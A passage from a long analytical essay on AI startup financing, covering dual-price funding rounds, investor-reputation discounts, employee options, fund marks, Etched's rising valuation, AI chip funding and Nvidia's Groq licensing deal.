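Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, replied that he had seen "some of this behavior" but that it was unfair to call it a Sequoia scam. He said it had happened about five times in his seven years at the firm. He explained that other investors will pay more than Sequoia for a popular company, usually an AI company. Sequoia therefore tries to separate its partner's work with the company from the supply of capital, which results in two tranches at different valuations.

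The two counts are hard to reconcile, and neither man published a list. Foody may have included deals he had only heard about, and Maguire may not know of every deal at his firm. Newcomer found that the practice was increasingly common, which supports Foody on the trend, but also that many firms besides Sequoia used it.

Maguire's explanation of the prices is plausible. A firm that finds the higher price excessive could still buy some shares at that price, as Foody says Sequoia does, if its average price is low enough. In the example above, the lead invests only a seventh of its money at the $1 billion price, and its average price is less than half that. An investor who thinks the company is worth $500 million could accept this deal.

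His reply doesn't address Foody's main complaint, which is about what companies and investors tell the public. Charging two prices doesn't require anyone to hide the lower one. Starcloud put $1.1 billion in its headline and left out the $250 million, and the reports on Aaru and Serval describe the same pattern. Foody's "everyone pretends" goes too far, since Starcloud did mention the two tranches, but a reader of its press release would have had no reason to suspect a fourfold difference. Investors in the higher-priced part can ask for the company's share records before they pay, while job candidates, customers and journalists usually can't.

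### How large a discount a famous investor gets

Defenders of dual-price rounds argue that a famous lead investor deserves a lower price because it brings more than money. It may help hire executives, introduce customers and reassure other investors. At Starcloud, for example, Benchmark's Chetan Puttagunta joined the board. Wesley Chan, co-founder of FPV Ventures, objects that only airlines can sell the same product at two prices, Lynch reports. But if the lead does provide this help, the company gets more from it than from an investor who contributes only money.

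Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation*, compared competing offers for the same startup, including those the founders turned down, to measure how much founders give up for such an investor. A simple comparison of completed deals can't measure this, since it shows experienced investors paying *more*, probably because they finance better startups.

Hsu surveyed about 300 young companies that had applied to an entrepreneurship program at MIT. Of the 149 that supplied data, 51 had received more than one offer for their first professional round, for a total of 148 offers. He mainly measured reputation by whether an investor had made more investments in the startup's industry than the median investor in the sample. Offers from investors above the median were at valuations 10 to 14 percent lower, relative to the startup's best offer, but the odds that a founder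 accepted them were still about three times as high.

Only 43 percent of the startups with several offers took the one with the highest valuation. Those that turned it down could have had a valuation 33 percent higher on average. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation* describes one company that chose an offer at $12.5 million over a higher one. The investor it chose had made 33 earlier deals in software services, compared with nine for the highest bidder.

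This supports the claim that founders accept a lower price for a better investor, but not discounts as large as the recent ones. If the best offer were $1 billion, Hsu's estimate would put an experienced investor's offer at $860 million to $900 million, while Redpoint made most of its Aaru investment at a valuation of $450 million. Gaps that large did occur in Hsu's sample but were far from typical. One founder turned down an offer more than three times as high as the one they accepted, and even that gap was smaller than Starcloud's.

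The comparison is partly unfair to the lead investors. The founders in Hsu's study chose between offers from investors who were each willing to finance the round. In a dual-price round, the investors who pay the high price may be buying only a few shares, and may be paying it only because the lead has already invested. Without Redpoint, Aaru might have had no offer near $1 billion. The true discount is the difference between the lead's price and the best offer the company could have had without that investor, and nobody outside the negotiations knows that figure.

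Hsu's study also has limits. More than 80 percent of the companies raised their Series A between 1998 and 2000, when money was unusually plentiful, and about three-quarters were in Massachusetts. Few founders let him see the term sheets, so he often couldn't check whether lower offers came with better terms. His measure of reputation separates experienced investors from less experienced ones, but Sequoia and Benchmark are among the most famous venture firms in the world and might command a larger discount.

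The difference that most weakens the defence is that a founder in a dual-price round takes the lower offer but announces the higher valuation, while a founder in Hsu's study who took a lower offer got a lower valuation. Hsu's results can justify giving the lead a discount, but not leaving that discount out of the announcement.

### Employees' options

Startups pay employees partly in stock options, which let them buy common shares later at a fixed exercise price. Under section 409A of the US tax code, an employee can owe extra tax if that price is below a common share's fair market value on the day of the grant. Companies therefore commission an independent appraisal, called a 409A valuation, about once a year and after major events such as a new round. Appraisers often start from the latest preferred stock price and estimate the value of common stock from it, using an option-pricing method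 like that of Gornall and Strebulaev.

A dual-price round makes the starting point ambiguous. Suppose an appraiser values a common share in the example at 30 percent of a preferred share. Starting from the $2.18 price gives an exercise price of about $0.65, and starting from the average of $1.28 gives about $0.38. An employee with 100,000 options would pay about $65,000 or $38,000 to exercise them, depending on the starting price. Lynch warns that employees may get options at inflated prices. According to PulseAugur's *VCs accused of 'dual-pricing' AI startup valuations*, appraisers should in theory use the blended value. That would remove much of this harm. Companies don't normally publish their appraisals, so outsiders can't tell how often employees get inflated prices.

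A correct appraisal wouldn't help an employee whose grant is too small. If the company offers a new engineer "$200,000 of stock" and divides by the headline price, she gets about 92,000 options, compared with about 157,000 if it divides by the average price. Employees can avoid this problem by asking what percentage of the company they are getting.

### Fund accounts and later investors

The lead's holding in the example cost $35 million and is worth $70 million at the price of the expensive part. If the fund uses that price as its mark (the value of the shares in its accounts), it reports a 101 percent gain within days. At the average price, the holding would be worth $41 million, a gain of 18 percent. Accounting rules require fair value, and a recent sale is evidence of it, but a sale of 2 percent of the company to investors eager to invest is weaker evidence than a larger sale. Foley &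 Lardner report that accountants have raised concerns about funds recording such gains immediately, when nobody can turn them into cash.

Investors who buy only at the higher price carry more risk than the lead, but the difference is smaller than Lynch suggests when she writes that the lead has far greater protection against losses. If all new shares have a standard 1X liquidation preference and rank equally, both groups would get their money back in a $450 million sale. They would fare differently in an IPO, where preferred stock usually converts into common stock. If the IPO valued the existing shares at $450 million, each would be worth $0.98. Investors who paid $2.18 would lose 55 percent, and the lead would lose about 10 percent on its combined purchases.

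The next investors will find both prices when they check the company's records. Foley & Lardner advise founders to document what changed between the two parts, because the conversation will be uncomfortable if they can't explain the gap. They add that some institutional investors already refuse to join such rounds. Investors will also compare the next round's price with the higher of the two. If the startup in the example later raised money at a pre-money valuation of $700 million, its new shares would cost $1.52, which is 41 percent above the lead's average price but 30 percent below what the other investors paid.

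The gap doesn't seem to have hurt Starcloud so far. One month after its March announcement, the company was telling investors it was in talks to raise at least $200 million at a post-money valuation of about $2.2 billion, according to Wayt and Hornstein in *Starcloud in Talks for $2.2 Billion Valuation as SpaceX Stirs Interest*. At that valuation, even investors who paid the high price in March would have a paper gain of about 80 percent.

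## What does a fast rise in valuation signal?

Most people who hear that a startup's valuation has doubled can't inspect its chip, contracts or accounts, so they treat the valuation as evidence about all three. The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when such evidence is credible. In his example, employers can't observe an applicant's ability, so they look at whether the applicant has a degree. If able people find studying easier than others do, a degree can identify them even if it taught them nothing useful.

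In general, a signal separates strong companies from weak ones if

cost to a strong company < benefit of seeming strong < cost to a weak company

Suppose a chip startup gains $50 million by seeming strong. Publishing an independent test costs it $5 million if its chip works and $80 million in lost business if it doesn't. Only a startup with a working chip will publish. If publishing cost $5 million either way, startups with and without working chips would publish, and outsiders would learn nothing.

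A high share price seems to fail this condition, because accepting one has no immediate downside. The company gives up fewer shares for the same money, which appeals to weak companies as much as to strong ones. The downside comes later, when the next investors compare their price with this one, and a weak company is more likely to fall short. But founders who expect to fail without the money have little reason to worry about that.

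The information in a price therefore comes mainly from the buyer, who loses money if the price is wrong.

### What a wrong price costs the buyer

Suppose a company worth $10 billion sells shares at a $20 billion valuation. Every buyer overpays by half of what it invests, but some buyers gain something besides the shares.

| Buyer | Invests | Overpays by | Other gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investor, large stake | $400m | $200m | None |
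| New investor, small stake | $10m | $5m | None |
| Existing investor with 5% | $100m | $50m | $500m on paper, on its earlier shares |
| Customer | $100m | $50m | Early supply of chips, perhaps worth $50m |

A new investor that puts in a large amount provides the best evidence, because it has the most to lose and nothing to offset the loss. A big fund might accept a $5 million loss just to own part of a popular company. An existing investor probably knows the company better, but it also has a reason to overpay.

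Jane Street already owned shares in Etched when it led the August round. The Next Web argued that this makes the deal a weaker advertisement than an investment by a customer who had already tried the product. That is a fair point about the publicity, but Jane Street is a proprietary trading firm, which trades its own money. It has no outside fund investors to impress with a paper gain, so its earlier shares gave it less reason to overpay than a venture fund would have had.

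### Buyers who are also customers or suppliers

Two of Etched's investors probably know more about its product than most venture funds do. Jane Street, Etched's first customer, has a rack in its own data center, and Hamid of Kleiner Perkins says it already runs production workloads there. A trade commentary, *Jane Street Leads Etched's $700 Million Round at a $21 Billion Mark* (2026), points out that such a customer is betting on its own workload as well as on a venture firm's estimate of the market. SK Hynix, the memory maker that invested in July, can presumably compare Etched's memory requirements with those of other chip companies.

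However, these buyers may be paying for more than the shares. Etched has not published how much Jane Street invested in August. Suppose it was $350 million, half of the round, and that early access to chips was worth $50 million to the firm. Jane Street would then have paid $350 million for shares it considered worth $300 million, and a company it valued at $18 billion would have announced a valuation of $21 billion. The side benefit would have to be worth about $170 million to explain the whole doubling since July. A promise of large deliveries might be worth that much, though a single rack can't be.

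Kleiner Perkins and Tiger Global, which are not known to buy AI chips, also invested in August. Their investment weakens the objection if they reached their own conclusions. But Hamid relied partly on Jane Street's judgment. His published reasons for investing include working silicon, more than $1 billion in contracts and Jane Street's use of the rack, which he called "an important proof point".

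Jane Street has also backed MatX, one of Etched's competitors. In February 2026 it led a $500 million round at MatX together with the investment firm Situational Awareness. MatX's design was still up to a year from tape-out, so Jane Street had no finished chip to test. A large user of computing power gains from having several suppliers compete for its orders, whichever does best. Jane Street's investment in Etched is good evidence that Etched's chip is useful, but weaker evidence that the company will beat its rivals.

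SK Hynix has a much larger relationship with Nvidia, Etched's main competitor. The day after Etched announced its July round, Nvidia (2026) and SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, announced a partnership worth more than $500 billion that includes long-term memory supply. Etched's July round was less than a thousandth of that amount. Investing in it was a cheap way for SK Hynix to maintain a relationship with a possible future customer.

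The usual worry about suppliers investing in customers is that they are in effect funding purchases of their own products. That matters less while memory is scarce. SK Hynix reported in July that requests for additional supply "continue to mount" (The Standard, *SK Hynix posts record profit flags sustained AI memory demand*), so it probably didn't need to invest in Etched to get its orders. Etched needed memory and could offer its supplier a place in a round shortly before the price doubled, but neither Sequoia Capital's July announcement nor Etched's August one mentions a guaranteed supply.

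### Do prominent partners cause success or pick it?

Etched also has backing from VentureTech Alliance, a fund tied to TSMC, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia rival Etched raises $800M with backing from Jane Street* (2026). Research on biotechnology companies suggests that connections like this impress investors.

Stuart, Hoang and Hybels (1999), in *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures*, proposed that outsiders who can't judge a young company rely on the prominence of its partners. They studied 301 venture-backed companies developing diagnostics and treatments, according to Chicago Booth's *Building a Name*. Using data on the companies' alliances, private financing histories and more than 30,000 patents, they found that companies with prominent partners went public faster and at higher valuations than comparable companies without them.

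The effect was larger when outsiders knew less about the company. Invitron was less than three years old at its IPO, and the researchers' estimates implied that having the chemicals company Monsanto as a shareholder raised its market value by 91 percent. For six-year-old Cytogen, whose shareholder American Cyanamid had a similar reputation, the predicted increase was less than 1 percent.

Monsanto may have helped Invitron with money and expertise, or its name may have reassured other investors. Or Monsanto may have recognized a good company early. The researchers used patent and financing data to compare companies that looked similar from outside, but a partner has usually seen more than the public record. The difference between young and old companies doesn't show which explanation is right, because a partner's inside knowledge is also most valuable when the company has no track record.

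Founders need to know which explanation is right, because they may have to accept a lower price to get a famous investor. It matters less to an outsider who only wants to predict success. If prominent partners pick good companies, their choice is informative even if they do nothing afterwards. Using valuation at IPO as the outcome is a more serious limitation for both groups. That valuation reflects what investors believed on the day, so a partner's name could have raised it without the company being any better.

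Stuart (2000), in *Interorganizational Alliances and the Performance of Firms*, argued that the most valuable partners are large companies and those with leading technology. TSMC and SK Hynix are large and have leading technology. Chicago Booth reports that Stuart found the same pattern in the semiconductor industry. If the pattern holds for Etched, the two companies' names helped it most before its chip worked and will matter less as customers report their own results.

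### What different audiences need to know

An engineer considering a job at a startup wants to know what her options may be worth in a few years, but the latest increase in the share price has already gone to people who joined before it. In the earlier example with 1 billion shares, Etched's preferred stock rose from $10.00 to $19.71 a share between the July and August rounds. If appraisers value a common share at 30 percent of a preferred share, an engineer hired after the July round can buy shares at $3.00 and one hired after the August round at $5.91. With 100,000 options each, the earlier hire has a paper gain of $291,000 and the later hire has none.

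Etched's high valuation can't have attracted most of its staff, because the company already had more than 400 employees when it came out of stealth in June, before either summer round. Those employees included engineers from Nvidia, Broadcom, Google's chip program and SK Hynix.

Customers need a supplier that will last long enough to repair the racks, update the software and deliver the next chip, and they have reason to worry. David Bennett, the chief customer officer of Tenstorrent, told the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo that most AI chip startups would go out of business. A startup's cash is better evidence that it will survive than its valuation is, because $700 million pays the same bills whether the company sold 3 percent or 30 percent of its shares to raise it.

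Prospective buyers can also test Etched's chips on a 2-megawatt cluster at its headquarters, according to SiliconANGLE. Before the first delivery, eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* listed independent benchmarks and named customers among the main things that business buyers still needed to see. Etched has since named Jane Street as a customer, but it describes its others only by type, such as AI companies and cloud providers.

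Memory makers use customer deposits, which are a better signal than valuation. SK Hynix has agreed on contracts with about ten customers, typically for five years, that include purchase commitments and deposits meant to hold buyers to their orders, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker secures five-year supply deals as HBM demand drives capacity expansion*. The Korea Times (2026) reported that chipmakers and their customers had also discussed prepayments of 30 to 40 percent. A deposit costs a buyer little if it takes delivery and a lot if it cancels, so it meets Spence's condition.

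On those terms, a startup that orders $500 million of memory would have to pay $150 million to $200 million up front. Etched would need 29 percent of what it raised in August to pay $200 million. A high valuation helps indirectly, because the company can sell fewer shares to raise the deposit. MatX's chief executive, Reiner Pope, said in an interview on Dailymotion that very large orders require "hundreds of millions of dollars" for supply chains before delivery.

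A high valuation may also be meant to influence other investors. Jason Shuman, a general partner at Primary, one of Etched's investors, called a huge headline valuation "an incredible strategy to scare away other VCs" from a startup's closest competitors. The idea is that funds won't back the second- or third-best company if the market already seems to have a winner. Temkin quotes him in *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices*, an article about AI startups generally.

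There is little sign that one AI chip startup's high valuation scares investors away from its rivals. MatX raised $500 million after Etched's $5 billion valuation had become public, and declined to give its exact valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026). Olix, a London competitor, had recently tripled its valuation to $3.3 billion when Etched announced its August round. Investors have been more afraid of Nvidia. In 2023, its dominance scared potential backers away from some chip startups, according to a Reuters report carried by 21st Century Chronicle. A startup would have to compete with Nvidia's hardware, software and established customer base. A rival startup's high valuation may even attract investors who missed its rounds and want to back a similar company.

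### The temptation to improve short-term results

A company that raises money every few months has a reason to make itself look good before each round. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, modeled the window dressing described earlier, in which a founder improves interim results so that the investor won't abandon the project. At a chip startup, engineers might put off fixing a fault in the memory system to spend a month tuning the software for the one AI model that investors will test.

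Whether a founder manipulates the company's results depends on what the investor holds. In their 1997 working paper, Cornelli and Yosha found that the founder always does so if the investor holds a simple mixture of debt and shares. Better results lower the risk that the investor closes the company, and the founder loses nothing by manipulating them.

Convertible debt can discourage a founder from exaggerating interim results. Suppose an investor is owed $20 million and can exchange the debt for 40 percent of the company, but has to decide soon after seeing the interim results. If the company ends up worth $100 million, the founder's share is $80 million if the investor kept the debt and $60 million if the investor converted. Impressive interim results make the company more likely to survive, but they also make the investor more likely to convert. With well-chosen terms, the founder no longer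 gains from exaggerating.

Back-to-back rounds mostly lack this protection. US venture investors do hold convertible stock, but they usually convert it when the company is sold or goes public, not after each set of results. A new round also sets a new price, so a good impression lets the founder keep more of the company, whereas in the model it can reduce her share. Investors therefore have to rely on their own checks, which is why tests like Jane Street's matter. There is no public evidence that Etched manipulated its results, but most of the published claims about its performance still come from Etched itself.

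### Why venture funds like rising marks

Investors also have short-term results to report. A venture fund typically lasts about ten years, and its managers try to raise the next one after three to six years, before they have sold most of their companies. Prospective investors in the new fund must therefore judge the current one partly by its marks, the estimated values of the companies it still holds.

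*Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* (Barber and Yasuda, 2015) studied 450 venture funds and 425 buyout funds (which buy control of established companies), all raised in the United States between 1993 and 2009. It ranked each fund against others started in the same year. Venture managers whose current fund was in the top quarter raised another at about 4.5 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter. Having an earlier top-quarter fund made no reliable difference.

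A single company can change a fund's rank. Suppose a fund has invested $200 million, including $20 million in Etched in December. After Etched's two step-ups, of 2.0 and 1.97, that holding is worth $79 million. If the fund's other companies are still worth what it paid, its total value is $259 million, or 1.29 times the money invested. The median venture fund in Barber and Yasuda's sample had a multiple of 1.04 after fees. The managers can show the gain on Etched to new investors even though they have received no cash from the company.

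Barber and Yasuda found that venture funds' ranks peaked just as the managers finished raising their next fund, and then fell. This can happen honestly if managers start raising money after a successful sale. But the ranks of funds whose managers had little reputation and few sales also peaked, and larger and more frequent markdowns followed, which suggests that some of these managers had inflated their marks. Venture funds' returns after fundraising were also consistent with inflated marks, but that result was not statistically significant.

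Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2018), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, studied 2,071 buyout and venture funds and found that exaggerating a fund's value usually fails. Managers who reported aggressive valuations were less likely to raise another fund. Among those who failed to raise one, performance tended to reverse near the end of the fund's life, as it would if investors had correctly distrusted the earlier valuations. Cash payments to investors, which are hard for a weak fund to imitate, and conservative valuations improved a manager's chances more than high returns did.

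Both studies find that some weak managers inflate their marks, and Brown and colleagues add that this usually doesn't work. Both use the combined value of each fund's holdings, so they can't show how investors treat a mark set by a sale of shares. A price that Jane Street paid is harder to dismiss than a manager's own estimate. It is most useful to a young fund that has an early stake in Etched and has sold few of its investments, because an established firm such as Sequoia can point to its record instead.

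## Why do investors pay so much for AI chip companies?

Investors pay more for AI startups than for other startups at the same stage. The *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares median pre-money valuations for that quarter, using data from the research company PitchBook.

| Round | AI startups | Other startups | AI premium | Part of an AI startup sold |
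|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $18.7m | $18.0m | 4% | 22.6% |
| Series A | $78.0m | $42.4m | 84% | 21.3% |
| Series B | $270.8m | $174.0m | 56% | 15.9% |
| Series C | $606.5m | $507.3m | 20% | 12.2% |
| Series D and later | $4,700m | $1,285m | 266% | 6.0% |

The last row has the largest premium but is weak evidence about chip companies, because most of its AI deals were for developers of large AI models, including OpenAI's $122 billion round. The premium is also unstable, as TNW put the ratio of AI to other valuations in late rounds at 6.6 by the second quarter, up from 3.7 in this table, although the median AI valuation had fallen to $3.95 billion. If the two figures cover the same deals, the ratio rose because the median for other startups roughly halved.

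Carta's data show a valuation premium for AI startups even without OpenAI's round. The data can't include that round, since all of Carta's customers together raised only $30.4 billion in the first quarter. The median Series A valuation was about $300 million for developers of foundation models and $55 million for startups outside AI, according to Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026). For 2025 as a whole, Walker (2026), in *State of Private Markets*, found an AI premium of 38 percent at Series A and 193 percent at Series E and later.

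None of these medians is for chip companies alone, but revenue allows a rough comparison. In the third quarter of 2025, investors paid 20 times revenue for AI startups and 8 times for others, according to the law firm Fenwick's *AI Startups Keep Their Market Edge in Q3 2025* (2025). At 20 times revenue, Etched's $21 billion valuation would require yearly revenue of $1.05 billion. Etched has announced contracts worth more than $1 billion but hasn't said how many years they cover. Its valuation would be ordinary for an AI startup only if it delivered nearly all of them within one year.

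### Where the chip money goes

In the first quarter of 2026, 80 semiconductor startups raised $8.4 billion, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering (2026). Eighteen of the rounds exceeded $100 million. Semiconductor Engineering's *Startup Funding Q4 2025* lists 12 rounds of at least that size in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 11 in the third, up from about six a quarter earlier. Rapidus, which is building a chip factory in Japan, raised a fifth of the $8.4 billion, and seven designers of AI processors raised about a third. More than half a dozen of the 80 companies had already raised money within the past year.

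*AI Chip Startup Funding 2025-2026* (2026), by New Market Pitch, which sells market research, counts only designers of AI chips for data centers. It lists $11.75 billion raised between July 2025 and early June 2026, but $5.55 billion of that came from Cerebras's IPO. The other 14 deals brought in $6.2 billion, a third of which also went to Cerebras.

Fractile's $720 million round and five others added $4.8 billion between July and mid-November 2026. The figures below come from Deutscher (2026), *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*, for SambaNova; Rojas (2026), *Tenstorrent raises $1.5 billion to challenge Nvidia on AI chips*, for Tenstorrent; and Dina (2026), *FuriosaAI Series D*, for the Korean company FuriosaAI. The last column assumes that all valuations are post-money.

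| Company | Reported in | Raised | Headline valuation | Part of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Etched | August | $700m | $21.0bn | 3.3% |
| SambaNova | July | $1,000m | $11.0bn | 9.1% |
| Etched | July | $300m | $10.3bn | 2.9% |
| Tenstorrent | October | $1,500m | $6.2bn | 24.2% |
| FuriosaAI | October | $620m | $2.9bn | 21.4% |

A few enthusiastic investors were enough to set Etched's valuation because the company needed buyers for only a thirtieth of its shares. Tenstorrent had to persuade many more investors to accept its price because it needed buyers for almost a quarter of its shares.

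FuriosaAI's valuation quadrupled, but part of that increase was the new money it raised. After subtracting that money, its share price rose only about 3.1-fold, if it issued no other shares. Dina (2026) reported in *SambaNova raises fresh funding at an $11bn valuation* that SambaNova's valuation rose about fivefold within months. The same correction gives a 4.5-fold rise in its share price.

### What a $21 billion valuation requires

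One way to judge Etched's August price is to work backwards from the return its buyers want. Suppose they want to triple their money in five years, about 25 percent a year, and later rounds dilute them by 20 percent. Suppose also that investors will then pay 30 times yearly profit for the company, and that it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit.

- value needed = $21bn × 3 ÷ 0.8 = $78.8bn
- yearly profit needed = $78.8bn ÷ 30 = $2.6bn
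- yearly revenue needed = $2.6bn ÷ 0.25 = $10.5bn

Cerebras, the closest public comparison, listed at a valuation of $40.6 billion (CB Insights, *State of AI Q2'26*, 2026). By November, its shares had fallen by about 45 percent (Garfinkle, *The cracks in venture are beginning to show*, 2026).

This calculation treats success as certain. If Etched has a one-in-three chance of success and its shares are worthless otherwise, success must make the company worth three times as much for the buyers to triple their money on average. It would have to be worth $236 billion and have yearly revenue of $31.5 billion. If revenue were $1 billion in 2027, it would have to grow by 137 percent a year to reach that level by 2031.

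In general,

revenue needed = valuation × return ÷ [(1 − dilution) × chance of success × value-to-profit ratio × net margin]

The next table starts from $31.5 billion and changes one assumption at a time. The ranges are judgments about what a reasonable investor might believe.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 in 3 | 60% to 10% | $17.5bn to $105bn |
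| Net margin | 25% | 50% to 15% | $15.8bn to $52.5bn |
| Return over five years | 3 times | 2 to 5 times | $21.0bn to $52.5bn |
| Value ÷ yearly profit | 30 | 45 to 20 | $21.0bn to $47.3bn |
| Further dilution | 20% | 10% to 40% | $28.0bn to $42.0bn |

The chance of success has the largest effect on how much revenue Etched needs, because people can disagree about it the most, and the net margin has the second largest. An optimist who assumes a 60 percent chance of success and a 50 percent margin needs Etched to reach $8.8 billion in revenue, while a skeptic who assumes a 20 percent chance and a 15 percent margin needs $87.5 billion.

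It is too harsh to assume that the August investors would get nothing back if Etched failed, since they probably have a liquidation preference. If a failed Etched still sold for enough to repay all its investors, the August investors would need to make seven times their money on success instead of nine, and the revenue needed would fall to $24.5 billion. An acquirer would have to pay about $1.9 billion today to repay all the investors, and more after each new funding round.

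Late rounds are usually safer investments. PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) found that outcomes vary less in Series D and later rounds than in early ones, but the exit value needed for a good return becomes "exceptionally large". Etched's August investors paid a late-stage price for a company that had shipped one rack, so they needed a very large exit without getting much of the usual reduction in risk.

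### Nvidia's profits and the growth of inference

The main reason to believe in such revenue is that Nvidia already earns far more. For the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia reported revenue of $57 billion and net income of about $32 billion, a net margin of 56 percent. At that rate, it sold $10.5 billion of products every 17 days. *The 10 Coolest Semiconductor Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Haranas, 2026) reports that worldwide chip sales should exceed $1.3 trillion in 2026, so even $31.5 billion would be only 2.4 percent of the market.

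A large market makes high revenue possible but not likely, since customers may not want a startup's chip. Nvidia's margins are a better argument for high valuations because they leave room for a cheaper competitor. Nvidia's gross margin in the same quarter was about 73 percent, so a chip that cost $10,000 to make would have sold for about $37,000. A startup whose chip cost $14,000 to make could charge $28,000 and have half of that left for engineers, sales staff and profit.

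Nvidia could match that price and keep a gross margin of 64 percent. It probably wouldn't do so for everyone, since a 24 percent cut on all its sales would have cost it almost $14 billion that quarter. It could instead offer discounts only to customers seriously considering a rival. A startup might therefore win a modest number of orders without a price war but face one when it tries to win many. That is a problem for a valuation that requires both large sales and good margins.

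Investors also expect demand for inference to grow faster than demand for training. A developer trains a model once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it, and an AI agent that works for hours uses much more computing power than a short conversation. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its agents worked six hours for every hour of human work by August. Such growth in demand could support several chip companies.

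But everyone in the industry can see this growth, and seven of the 15 deals in New Market Pitch's list were for companies that specialize in inference. Nvidia is competing for this business too. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented its Blackwell chips as suited to both training and large-scale inference, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025). Inference may also become cheaper as software improves, in which case the number of answers would grow faster than spending on chips.

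### Buyers who want a second supplier

A company that spends billions of dollars a year on Nvidia's chips has good reasons to want an alternative supplier, because it could then negotiate harder and would suffer less from a shortage at one supplier. Jane Street's investments in Etched and MatX fit this explanation. AMD's investment in Cerebras's February round and Marvell's investment in MatX's round fit it too, although chip companies may also invest to learn what startups are doing.

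However, a buyer can get much of the benefit of an alternative to Nvidia without buying many of the alternative's chips. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion a year with Nvidia and gets a 5 percent discount after testing a startup's racks. The cloud company saves $500 million, but the startup that made the discount possible may have sold it only $100 million of hardware, a fifth of that amount.

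The second supplier also doesn't have to be a startup. AMD's chips compete directly with Nvidia's, and the largest cloud companies design their own. Google has used its own AI chips since 2015, and Amazon offers its Trainium chips to cloud customers. In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of Google's chips. A cloud company can be sure of at least one large customer, itself, and doesn't need to profit on each chip. Competition from cloud companies is a stronger objection to the startups' valuations than competition from Nvidia, because the cloud companies are also the customers who could most easily supply $10 billion of revenue.

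The startups' best prospects are probably buyers outside this group. A trading firm that runs its own data center, as Jane Street does, may not want to rent chips from a cloud company, and cloud companies without successful chips of their own have to buy them from other companies. It is much less clear whether such customers would spend $31.5 billion a year with one startup.

### How scarce are the teams?

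Another argument for high prices is that very few teams can design a competitive AI chip. In *AIP PR start-ups need ink*, Peddie (2026) tracks 110 private companies that make AI processors, but far fewer attract large sums. New Market Pitch's list includes only 11 companies, and 13 of its 15 deals were for companies that had raised money before.

Investors seem to pay for experience before there is a product. Bloomberg Law reported that MatX's founders both came from Google's chip business. Unconventional AI, which hopes to build computers that work on different physical principles, raised $475 million in a seed round in December 2025, about 110 times the median AI seed round in early 2026.

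Experienced founders are scarce, which can explain why investors pay a high price for a company with only a design. It explains less of the rise in Etched's valuation from $10.3 billion to $21 billion, since the team was the same in July and August. By then Etched had a working chip with a paying customer, which few startups had. That advantage will shrink as competitors finish their designs. Positron, for example, expects to send its chip to the factory around the end of 2026 and to start production in early 2027.

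### The Groq deal

Investors in a team with rare skills can also hope that a larger company will buy it. Their best example is Groq, which Jonathan Ross founded in 2016 after working on Google's AI chips. Groq's chips hold an AI model in hundreds of megabytes of SRAM, a fast memory built into the chip, which shortens the wait for an answer (Constellation Research, *Nvidia's Groq deal*, 2025).

Groq's valuation rose from $2.8 billion in August 2024 to $6.9 billion in September 2025, when it raised $750 million. On 24 December 2025, Groq and Nvidia announced a "non-exclusive licensing agreement" for Groq's technology. CNBC reported that Nvidia was buying the company for $20 billion. CNBC's main source was Alex Davis, whose firm Disruptive had invested in Groq. The $20 billion figure was about right, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), but Nvidia didn't buy any shares.

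Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired Ross, company president Sunny Madra and around 90 percent of the employees. Groq remained an independent company under its former finance chief, Simon Edwards, and kept its cloud service. Axios described the deal as one of several recent ones that seem designed to avoid antitrust problems. Competition authorities would have reviewed a $20 billion purchase of a competitor, and a license that leaves the competitor in business is harder to challenge.

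The payments resembled those in a sale. The following list is based on what people close to the deal told Axios. Vested shares are those an employee has earned by working at the company long enough.

| Recipient | Payment |
|---|---|
| Most shareholders | Cash per share at a $20bn valuation, with about 85% up front, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of 2026 |
| Employees who joined Nvidia | Cash for vested shares, and Nvidia stock that vests over time for the others |
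| About 50 of those employees | Cash for all their shares |
| Employees who stayed | Cash for vested shares, and a stake in the remaining business |
| Employees with less than a year at Groq | Some payment, because Groq waived the usual one-year wait |

The September investors paid $750 million for 10.9 percent of Groq. At a $20 billion valuation their shares were worth about $2.2 billion, so they nearly tripled their money in about three months. Those who bought in August 2024 made about 6.4 times their money if Groq issued no other new shares in between. For many employees it was the first real chance to turn their shares into cash, since Groq had never organized a sale of existing shares.

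The deal shows that an established company will pay a large amount for an AI chip startup that has not displaced Nvidia. The outlook for acquisitions of AI companies in general is also good. In October, Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection and Amazon was in talks to buy Decart, according to PitchBook's *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling; new era for new energy* (2026), which predicts that AI companies will be acquired more often than they go public.

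But Groq's investors did well because they had bought at $6.9 billion or less. A deal of the same size would value Etched slightly below its August price. Tripling the August buyers' money would take a deal about four times as large, which only a handful of companies could afford. Several of them already have their own chips, and Nvidia now has a license to Groq's. The median acquisition of a US startup in 2026 was worth $200 million, according to TNW, and the xAI and Wiz exits made up 81.2 percent of total exit value in the first quarter, according to PitchBook (2026).

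The unusual form of the deal could also hurt investors who paid a high price. Under the usual US contract terms, a liquidation preference applies when somebody buys the company or takes an *exclusive* license to substantially all of its technology. Nvidia's license was non-exclusive. This made little difference to Groq's investors, because the payment per share was far above what any of them had paid. If Etched made a similar deal at half its valuation, investors who bought in August might have to argue about whether they get their money back first.

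### Nvidia's software and supply

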